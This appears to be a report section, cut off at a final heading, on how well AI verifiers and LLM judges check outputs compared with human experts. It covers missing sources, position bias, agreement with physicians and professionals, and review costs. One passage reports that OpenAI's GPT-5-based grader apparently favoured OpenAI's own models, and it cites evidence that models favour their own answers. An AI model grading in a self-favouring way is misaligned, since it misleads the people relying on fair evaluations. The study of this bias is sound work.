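Checking can also become harder as the generator improves. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger generators, checking helped less, presumably because the remaining errors were subtler. Some properties are also hard to check because they cover every possible case. For example, making sure that no attacker can break into a website is a much bigger job than seeing whether it works, which Wei notes anyone can do quickly, even if the site took engineers years to write.

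### What can a verifier do with search or code execution?

A verifier that can run code can observe what a program does instead of predicting it from the text. With the billing program described earlier, for example, it could enter a refund and check the total. Running the code also gives the verifier some protection against repeating errors in the program's logic. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) cites earlier evidence that verifiers reading an incorrect response tend to make similar mistakes.

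Search similarly lets a verifier check facts. A verifier with access to the hospital's records could look for earlier strokes in old letters and use a calculator to add up the score. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that tools often improved verdicts. They helped most with advanced programming tasks and also helped with long factual answers, but results on advanced mathematics were mixed. The tools also made the verifier more complicated and expensive.

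Tools help most when there is something definite to run or look up. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that running code can show whether it works, but the quality of a written summary of the code depends on human perception. A verifier also has to choose the right test, which the human programmers in the earlier study often failed to do.

### What does a verifier miss without the source?

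*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured what happens when a verifier cannot read the material an output depends on. In one case, a user wanted to know what homeowners pay on average to build a second floor. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. A verifier checked this careful-sounding reply three times without the passages and never found an error. When it could also read the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and potentially up to $500.

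The researchers repeated this comparison across public datasets, keeping the model and its instructions the same and changing only whether the model received the source material, which varied by task.

| Task and dataset | Withheld from the verifier | What it still received |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on retrieved passages (RAGTruth) | The passages | The answer |
| Translation (WMT-MQM) | The original sentence | The translation |
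| News summaries (FRANK) | The article | The summary |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | The instruction | The response and a list of possible requirements |
| Questions and dialogue (HaluEval) | The supporting facts | The answer, with the question or earlier dialogue |
| Checking claims (LLM-AggreFact) | The source document | The claim |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | The problem | The worked solution |

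The clearest result comes from Kumar and colleagues, who tested three models on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims passed, so guessing scores 50%. The models scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but using it did very little to make up for the missing document.

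A future model with more knowledge might do better on public facts, such as building costs, but it would still lack the information in a patient's private notes.

A missing source can also lead a verifier to reject correct sentences. On the news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. Counting only the errors caught would wrongly suggest that the article made the verifier worse.

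On the retrieved-passage answers, the size of the gain from seeing the passages depends on how strictly the researchers matched the verifier's complaints to errors. A lenient method counted 366 of 562 errors as caught without the passages and 514 with them. A strict method, based on overlapping quotations, showed no gain, because the verifier without the passages quoted so much of each answer that its quotations nearly always overlapped the faulty part. The claim-checking result does not have this problem because each claim has a single human label.

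Source material also helped less with some tasks than with others. For long-document summaries, balanced accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because the model could not use such a long text well. For translations out of English, the share of errors the verifier found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it had the original sentence.

### How much of the source does it need?

A verifier may need only a small, well-chosen part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave a verifier only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. For the discharge summary, selecting the right lines would be the hard part. If the draft doesn't mention a stroke, a search for text similar to the draft could easily miss the source line that does.

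Replacing the source with a document of similar length from another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Burying the true source among up to ten irrelevant documents was much less harmful, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. In another test, numbering the source sentences and making the verifier cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, with almost no loss of detection. The citations also show a human reviewer where to check each complaint.

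Reference answers hurt the verifier on one task and helped it on another. Adding a human-written summary to the news article lowered its balanced accuracy from 76.9% to 61.8%. Kumar and colleagues think the verifier treated the reference as the standard and so rejected true sentences that the reference left out. On questions with only one right answer, the verifier scored 91.9% with the reference alone, higher than the 85.2% it scored with the supporting facts, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference.

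Kumar and colleagues built a verifier from a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, instead of using a chatbot. On answers based on retrieved passages, it found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported, and it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct summaries in another dataset.

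### What happens when the generator acts on the verifier's complaints?

Many systems return the verifier's criticisms to the generator, which then revises its output. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions such as a word limit or a required format. A program, not a model, counted how many requirements each response met before and after revision. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. This fell to 70% when the generator revised using criticisms from a verifier given only the response. It rose to 88% when the verifier was also given the instruction, but simply telling the generator to revise raised it to 87%.

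Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme test, but the generator still lost 8 percentage points in a more realistic version, where the verifier saw the user's basic request but not the detailed requirements. This is similar to a hospital giving its verifier the notes but not the rules for writing summaries.

The harm partly depends on the task. On factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with feedback from a verifier that lacked the source, but it also fell to 74% with only an instruction to revise, so the verifier's complaints themselves may have done little damage. With the relevant material, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved results on instructions, factual questions and arithmetic, but Gemini 2.5 Flash made the arithmetic slightly worse.

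The broad contrasts in this study are more reliable than its exact figures. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before most of the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met the threshold they had set, although 50 were in the right direction.

### Can a verifier be consistent and still be wrong?

The verifier in the house-extension example passed the same faulty reply three times. Repeating a check may expose random variation, but it doesn't help when every run misses the same error.

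Norman and colleagues studied this on a larger scale, with 21 verifiers from nine providers, three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. They ran 16 of the verifiers several times on the same pairs of answers. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But it strongly favored one answer position, choosing the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased verifier. Its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly consistent and strongly biased by position, but its JudgeBench kappa was higher, at 0.578.

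Raw agreement overstated the performance of all 21 verifiers on MT-Bench, where it exceeded their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, so a buyer can't correct an advertised agreement rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. For a hospital, a test of correctness is more relevant. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two contrasting benchmarks, reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, and repeating each check at least three times. They switched off extended reasoning in several models to keep the comparison fair, so those models might do better in normal use.

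### How much do order, length and wording matter?

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four verifiers on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing them each pair in both orders. When the verifiers had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120b, and 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would reverse about half of the verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that swapping the order reversed GPT-5.2's verdict in 55.6% of pairs on one set of long answers.

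The problem is smaller when one answer is clearly better. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the typical verifier reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. The bias often favors whichever answer comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in five languages, found an average preference for the first answer in every language and on every criterion, including truthfulness and safety.

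The usual remedy for the order effect is to ask in both orders, but combining the two verdicts can make the results less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on adversarial examples. Judging each output separately, as *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) did, removes the order effect and suits a hospital that has only one draft to check.

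Evidence is mixed on whether verifiers favor longer answers. Early research found that they did, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 models. *Judging the Judges* tested this more directly by adding filler to one of two answers. Gemini and Llama models preferred the padded version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All of them usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A preference for padding may show up in deliberate tests but not in ordinary comparisons, so it makes sense to test the particular model in use.

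Verifiers can also mistake style for correctness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which verifiers favored an authoritative tone and fluent prose. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined verifiers that compare answers about images, and found that they tended to choose the more informative answer even when it was wrong. They scored above 65% on the original test, where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A verifier that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original test and 50% on the modified one.

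The wording of the verifier's instructions also matters. Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms on satisfied requirements from 55% to 41% by asking whether a response met every requirement instead of whether it was good. Including more of the task in the prompt did not always help. When the verifier checked answers to factual questions without the supporting facts, it wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers if it saw only the answer, and 54% if it also saw the question. A likely explanation is that the question led the verifier to recall its own answer and then reject correct answers that differed from it, though the prompts also differed slightly in other ways.

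## How often do AI verifiers reach the same verdict as experts?

AI verifiers agree with an expert roughly as often as a second expert does. On OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, they do slightly better than a second physician, and across a wide range of office work they do about five percentage points worse than a second professional. But experts often disagree with each other, so matching a second expert's level of agreement is a lower standard than it sounds. The few cases on which a verifier and an expert differ can also include the most dangerous ones.

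### What is the right yardstick?

Suppose two cardiologists review a set of difficult discharge summaries. Each reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 68% of the summaries, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. A perfect verifier would agree with each cardiologist only 80% of the time. A verifier that is right 85% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, would agree with each of them 71% of the time. A hospital that looked only at this agreement rate might reject the verifier, although it is more accurate than the cardiologists.

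Agreement between AI verifiers and experts should be compared with agreement among experts. Both figures should use the same measure and come from the same outputs, because a verifier tested on easy cases will look better than experts who double-checked hard ones.

The choice of measure matters because a verifier can rank answers much as people do and still give the wrong marks. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, give the example of a verifier that marks every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human marks might be 0.95, but its kappa only 0.45. They had 54 models grade 1,994 answers, each against a reference answer, and three trained annotators graded the same answers. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.801. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human mark, but only 27 of those agreed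 with the annotators at least about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Han and colleagues call four of these 27 models "super-consistent", meaning that they agreed with people more than people usually agree with each other. The label doesn't mean much, because the estimate of normal human variation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and tiny differences can decide which label a model gets. GPT-4.5 was classed only as "human-like", even though its kappa of 0.806 was slightly higher than the 0.804 of one of the four "super-consistent" models.

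Some researchers now base the pass mark for an AI verifier on how well experts agree with each other. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior Chinese physicians separately judged the same 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. The AI grader passes if it scores no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average. The second condition is rather lenient, because a smaller study has a wider interval, which makes it easier for the grader to pass.

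### Professional work in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), published by OpenAI in September 2025, covers more occupations than any other comparison here. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks require work products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared models' work with a human expert's. They saw the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and explained their choice in detail.

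Each model attempted each task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so some graders may have guessed which work came from a model.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's verdict and A for the automated grader's, the agreement on one piece of work is the average of

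1 − |H − A|

Identical verdicts score 1 and opposite verdicts score 0. If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, the score is 0.5. Agreement between two randomly chosen experts is scored the same way.

The automated grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8%. The five-point gap is larger than it looks because the scale effectively starts near 50%. A grader that called every pair a tie would score at least 50%, since it would earn half a point whenever the expert had a preference. The automated grader exceeded 50% by 15.7 points, about three-quarters of the experts' margin of 20.8 points. Patwardhan and colleagues did not correct for chance, arguing that statistics such as kappa are less directly applicable to scores with three ordered values. But Han and colleagues used a weighted form of kappa on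 that kind of scale, so a correction was possible.

The averages also depend on which models the graders judge. Both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. If the human's work were better in 90% of pairs, a grader that always chose it would score 90%. Close contests are harder to grade and are becoming more common. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and current models are much stronger, so an equally skilled grader would probably score lower on their work.

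The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader often could not grade them or was unlikely to do so reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. Three of the excluded tasks were software jobs in other programming languages. The 65.7% figure may not apply to companies whose work depends on tasks like the excluded ones.

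The grader was also less reliable on capable models from OpenAI, its own developer. Part of the reason may be that good work is harder to judge, which lowers agreement among people too. But the grader came closest to the experts' level on models from other companies, which suggests some bias towards OpenAI's. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. An OpenAI-based grader is therefore poorly suited to comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's. OpenAI released the grader to the public as an experimental service but still recommends human experts.

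### Medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote for grading responses. A response might gain points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viruses, or lose them for advising a double dose of a blood thinner after a missed one. An AI grader decides whether a response meets each criterion.

OpenAI measured the grader with macro-F1, which gives both possible verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, F1 is

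F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the grader correctly gives that verdict, FP the number of times it gives it wrongly, and FN the number of times it fails to give it when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". For the checker in the earlier table of 1,000 discharge summaries, F1 is 0.96 for "right" and 0.65 for "wrong", so macro-F1 is 0.80. A checker that accepted everything would have a macro-F1 of only 0.47.

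*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 responses with 6,200 physician verdicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, close to the 0.709 in OpenAI's original test, while the physicians scored 0.681 against each other. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build open medical models, ran the same comparison with a newer grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the full set of physician verdicts. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. In both tests, the AI grader agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, but none of the scores were very high.

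These results cover only some of the criteria the graders apply. The physicians gave verdicts on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, but most of the benchmark's criteria were each written for a single conversation. When Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written answers above its search results), 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria, or 85%, were conversation-specific.

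GPT-4.1 and Gemma agree with physicians about equally well on the general criteria, but they gave quite different scores to the same model, gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 gave it 53.0% on the full benchmark and 22.8% on the hardest conversations, while Gemma gave it 59.9% and 34.4%. On the general criteria alone, Gemma gave the lower score, 84.2% compared with 90.6% from GPT-4.1. Gemma is evidently more lenient on the specific criteria, but the physicians' verdicts don't cover those, so we can't use them to tell which grader is more accurate.

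Physicians also differ when they apply criteria they have already approved. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L*. Two physicians independently reviewed each rubric and approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. When they used the criteria to judge a model's response, they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

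Criteria can also be wrong for where a hospital uses them. Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation, which kept details such as foreign ambulance numbers and American blood-pressure guidelines. Among the criteria they had changed, the AI grader's verdict differed between the two versions 17.7% of the time, while just rerunning the grader changed 7.3% of verdicts. The overall ranking of 18 models stayed roughly the same, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed the differences.

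An AI verifier's score also depends on which physicians it is compared with. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two separate groups of physicians each decided, in the same 82,500 cases, whether a response met a criterion. The benchmark's AI judge had a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. This difference of 0.036 is larger than the AI graders' 0.026 lead over physicians on HealthBench, so a different group of physicians might have reversed the HealthBench result.

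OpenAI launched a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026 to test consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). It has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and adjusts its scores for length because longer answers can sway an automated grader. The agreement figures for the original HealthBench may not apply to it, because the questions are different and come from a different kind of user.

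### Tax law and business cases

Experts can disagree about marks even in tax law, which has exact rules. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a test from 115 questions in German university tax exams. They split each official solution into separate legal statements worth a set number of points, and an AI grader gave full or partial credit for each statement. Three people with a background in tax law independently graded 20 of the same statements. All three gave the same mark for only three of them. Their intraclass correlation was 0.367, which means that about 37% of the variation in marks came from differences between the answers and the rest came from the graders.

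The AI grader's marks nevertheless followed the human graders' average quite closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.718 over 59 statements. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.718 means that the AI grader and the human average ordered about 86% of pairs the same way.

Wind and colleagues found similar correlations for the four models whose answers they checked, and concluded that the grader did not favor any of them. The correlations can't establish this, because if the grader added a point to every answer from one model, the order of that model's answers would stay the same, and so would its tau. To rule out favoritism, they would have to compare the average marks that people and the AI gave each model.

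Agreement seems weaker on open-ended business questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school cases. An AI grader marked the answers using checklists drawn from the instructors' solutions. Three people with business-school grading experience wrote their own checklists and marked the answers before seeing the AI's. On the ten assignments that all three marked, the AI's marks had a rank correlation of 0.54 with theirs. Ten assignments are too few for a precise estimate, and the correlation reflects differences between the checklists as well as differences in how the people and the AI judged the answers.

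The graders then rated 96% of the AI's marks acceptable or mainly acceptable. In 74% of cases they thought the AI's mark was at least as good as their own. These ratings are an easier test of the AI than the correlation of 0.54, because several marks can be acceptable for the same essay, and people who see a suggested mark tend to move towards it, as the Greek teachers did.

Patel and colleagues also had three AI graders mark three models' answers to all 615 questions. The graders all ranked the models in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 35% of individual questions. The choice of grader therefore probably matters little to a company choosing a model, but it could change whether a manager trusts a particular analysis.

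### Dietetics and mental health in 2024

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert read 25 questions from their field, with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 chose between the same answers and agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. When the researchers told it to act as an expert in the field, agreement rose to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

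Each field had 25 questions, so a rise of four points is just one question and gives little evidence that the instruction to act as an expert helped. The instruction seemed to hurt on some narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer, where agreement with the psychologists fell from 70% to 40%.

The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, but GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. GPT-4 also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas the experts wanted answers short enough for a worried patient to absorb. When Szymanski and colleagues gave the same questions to members of the public, GPT-4 agreed with the public 80% of the time, more often than it agreed with the experts. The researchers suggest this is because developers train models largely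 on ratings from ordinary users.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and the HealthBench results show that later models, when given physicians' criteria, can agree with physicians as well as physicians agree with each other. GPT-4's task was somewhat different because it had to choose the better answer without a list of criteria. The 2024 percentages shouldn't be used to describe current verifiers, but a hospital should still check whether its verifier favors answers that patients like or answers that clinicians consider safe.

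### Where is agreement highest?

The studies use different measures, so each row of this table makes sense only on its own.

| Task | Measure | Two people | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an answer with a reference answer (Han and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.80 | Up to 0.81 |
| Decide whether a health answer meets a general criterion (Agnoli and colleagues) | Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choose the better piece of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Agreement, half credit for some ties | 71% | 66% |
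| Choose the better dietetics answer (Szymanski and colleagues) | Agreement | 75% | 64–68% |
| Choose the better mental health answer (Szymanski and colleagues) | Agreement | 72% | 60–64% |

The AI verifiers did about as well as people when they were given written criteria, and worse when they had to judge overall quality. This is probably because writing the criteria takes much of the expertise. Once a physician has decided that a good answer must tell the user to call an ambulance, checking whether it does so mostly takes careful reading. When experts are asked only which answer is better, each has to decide how much accuracy, tone and length should count, and a verifier may weigh them differently.

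The tasks and models in the table differ as well as the criteria, so the table can't fully test this explanation. A narrower question also doesn't always raise agreement. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 agreed with psychologists about accuracy 80% of the time, but with dietitians only 56% of the time.

Clear criteria can also produce agreement by limiting what experts and verifiers check. Patel and colleagues note that their grader checks whether an answer satisfies each checklist item but doesn't look for false statements elsewhere in the answer. Suppose the hospital's rubric requires a summary to mention every earlier stroke and list the current medication. A cardiologist and a verifier who both followed the rubric exactly would give full marks to a draft that met these requirements but also contained a made-up penicillin allergy.

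### How can a verifier match the average expert better than another expert does?

Individual experts have habits that their colleagues don't share. One tax grader may be strict about citing the right paragraph, while another forgives a missing citation if the sum is correct. When researchers average several experts' marks, these habits partly cancel out. An AI verifier without strong biases can be close to that average even when no single expert is.

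If each grader's mark is a shared judgment plus an independent personal deviation, and two graders' marks correlate at 0.37 (about the reliability in the tax study), then one grader's marks would correlate at about 0.45 with the average of two others. A verifier that reproduced the shared judgment perfectly would correlate at 0.61 with one grader and at 0.80 with the average of three.

The verifier is equally good in both comparisons, so the rise from 0.61 to 0.80 comes entirely from averaging the human marks. Comparing the 0.80 with the 0.37 between two individual graders therefore does not show that the verifier is more than twice as good as a person. A fairer test would score each expert against the combined verdict of the other experts, and the verifier against the same kind of combined verdict.

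The average expert can also be wrong. In the audits of Humanity's Last Exam, averaging the reviewers' judgments would sometimes have hidden what a single well-informed reviewer knew. A verifier that closely matches the typical expert will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why can high agreement hide serious errors?

Serious errors are usually rare, so they have little effect on an agreement rate. In *MeditronFO*, a clinician checked 60 items of medical training data and flagged four for unsafe recommendations. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, each found two of the four. Gemini's kappa of 0.46 implies that it also raised two false alarms. It therefore agreed with the clinician on 56 of the 60 items (93%), the same rate that a judge that never flagged anything would have had.

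On HealthBench, Gemma agreed with physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with each other. In this audit, it found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations that the clinician flagged. These counts are small and rely on a single clinician, who may also have missed errors, so they don't give a reliable detection rate. But they show that a good result on general criteria is weak evidence that a model will find specific, dangerous mistakes.

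The researchers caught more of the bad items with a broader screen, in which the judges scored each item on five criteria and any item with a negative score on at least one was rejected. With Gemini as the judge, this screen caught nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected, but it also rejected 17 of the 50 acceptable items. With Gemma, it caught eight of the ten and rejected 11 of the 50. This may be a reasonable trade for training data, since developers can easily replace a lost item. But a hospital that screened its summaries this way would have to ask its doctors to reread about 22% to 34% of the good ones.

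A random sample is also a poor way to measure how well a verifier catches rare errors. If 1% of the hospital's summaries contain a dangerous mistake, a sample of 200 will include about two such summaries. The verifier could miss both and still agree with the cardiologists 99% of the time. The hospital would learn more by testing the verifier on several dozen summaries with known dangerous mistakes, to count how many it catches, and on a set of good summaries, to count how many it wrongly flags.

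### Does the same score mean the same reasons?

Two reviewers can give the same rating for different reasons. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared two human cybersecurity experts with two AI evaluators. All four used the same rubric to rate 71 short technical explanations and justify their ratings. Cotoranu measured how similar the justifications were in meaning and how their information was structured. The human experts' justifications varied more than the AI evaluators' did, even when the experts had given the same rating.

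This study was exploratory and had only four evaluators. The similarity between the AI evaluators might partly reflect a common writing style, and the justifications, whether from AI or humans, may not show what produced the ratings. Still, the experts' explanations differed in ways that a table of matching scores would not have shown.

Suppose a cardiologist and a verifier both reject a draft of a hospital summary, the cardiologist because it leaves out the stroke and the verifier because the medication list is badly formatted. The hospital's records would count this as agreement. But if the generator then fixes only the formatting, the verifier will pass the new draft even though it still leaves out the stroke.

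## What do expert reviews and AI checks cost?

An expert review of a substantial piece of professional work costs about $90 at ordinary wages and can cost well over $1,000 at a large law firm's rates. An AI check of similar work costs between about 40 cents and $3. But that is often the smallest part of the total cost, which also includes the time people spend looking into the AI's objections and the losses from errors it misses.

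### What does an expert review cost?

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, provides the most useful figures. Patwardhan et al. estimated that a professional needed 404 minutes on average to produce one deliverable, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. The experts estimated their own production times, and colleagues checked those estimates. Monitoring software recorded the review times. It timed graders on their first look at a task, so someone who reviews the same kind of work every day would probably be faster.

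These costs use median wages, about $47 an hour for the reviews. The researchers warn that this probably understates what such experienced people cost. *JudgmentBench* (2026), for which 51 lawyers judged AI-written work, valued large-firm attorneys' time at $1,000 an hour and its other lawyers' time at $125. At those rates, a 109-minute review would cost about $1,800 or $227. The lawyers were asked to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, which would cost $333 or $42. *Metric Match* (2026) puts expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour and notes that some of their labeling tasks take several hours.

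### How much does a model save once someone reviews its work?

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of a method they call "try 1 time, then fix it". An expert reviews the model's deliverable and, if it isn't good enough, does the job personally. The expected cost is

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, w the model's success rate and H the cost of doing the work by hand. GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time and cost less than a dollar per deliverable. Leaving out that dollar, the expected cost is

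$86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $306

This is 1.18 times cheaper than the $361 for an unaided expert. The model would be 474 times cheaper if nobody reviewed or redid its work, so nearly all of the apparent saving depends on skipping the check.

A weak model can make the work more expensive. With GPT-4o, which succeeded only 12.5% of the time, the method cost about 11% more than having the expert do everything, because the expert reviewed many unusable drafts. At GDPval's average costs, trying the model once saves money only if it succeeds more than 24% of the time, which is the cost of a review (R) divided by the cost of having the expert do the task (H).

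In the GPT-5 example, redoing failed work costs $220 per deliverable, compared with $86 for review. Better models reduce the cost of redoing work but not the cost of review, so review becomes the larger cost once the success rate passes 76%. Even if a model never failed, having an expert check every deliverable would still cost $86 each, which limits the saving to about 4.2 times. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the total is about $222 per deliverable, and 99% of that is review.

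The $306 estimate counts a deliverable as a failure if graders preferred the human's. This inflates the cost, because many of the losing deliverables were usable. When other experts re-rated GPT-5's failures, they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the expected cost would fall to about $150, more than half of it for review.

The formula is also too optimistic because it leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. If reviewers missed half of these and each missed failure cost $10,000, the average loss would be about $92 per deliverable, which is more than the review itself costs.

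Running a model can cost more than it did in GDPval. For *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) spent more than $57,000 on about 2,000 attempts to build financial spreadsheets, or about $28 per attempt. Human work would still cost much more, since the hardest of these spreadsheets would take an experienced modeler an estimated 33 hours.

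### What does an AI check cost?

The closest published comparison with GDPval's reviews comes from investment banking. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had AI verifiers check the spreadsheets, slides and documents that AI agents had produced for 24 tasks. Such tasks take a banker five hours on average. Each task had a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria, and bankers' verdicts on every criterion served as the reference labels. The table shows prices for Gandalf, a verifier the researchers built that opens the files and runs its own checks. F1 measures how well Gandalf identified criteria that the work failed to meet.

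| Model and setup | Price per task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, rubric split into two sessions | $0.41 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, two sessions | $0.58 | 0.883 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two sessions | $1.88 | 0.866 |
| GPT-5.4, two sessions | $2.06 | 0.892 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four criteria per session | $2.99 | 0.870 |

At these prices, an AI check costs between 1/210 and 1/29 as much as GDPval's $86 review. Running the check three times to see whether its verdict changes would cost $1.23 to $9. These figures exclude the cost of the computers that run the verifier's tools.

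Spending more on AI checks doesn't reliably make them more accurate. GPT-5.4-Mini did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than a third of the price. Splitting the rubric into many small sessions barely improved Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts but made it seven times as expensive, because it had to reopen the same files repeatedly.

A badly designed check can cost more than the expert. AutoRubric, another verifier in the study, resends the full record of the agent's work to the model for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, this cost $189 for a single task, and the researchers stopped the run. Even with the cheap Gemini model, the four verifiers they compared cost 0.7 to 5.6 times as much as generating the work.

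Short items are much cheaper to check. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged short written rationales for about 1.7 cents and two seconds each. The researchers estimated that three crowd workers would cost 60 cents, assuming each worked for one minute at $12 an hour; an expert would cost more.

The price of AI checks will probably fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and the researchers caution that they are an imperfect guide to market prices. If the 13-fold rate applied to checking, the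 $2.06 check would cost 16 cents a year later. For a company that also pays $86 for an expert review, this would reduce the combined cost by only about 2%.

### What does it cost to catch one error?

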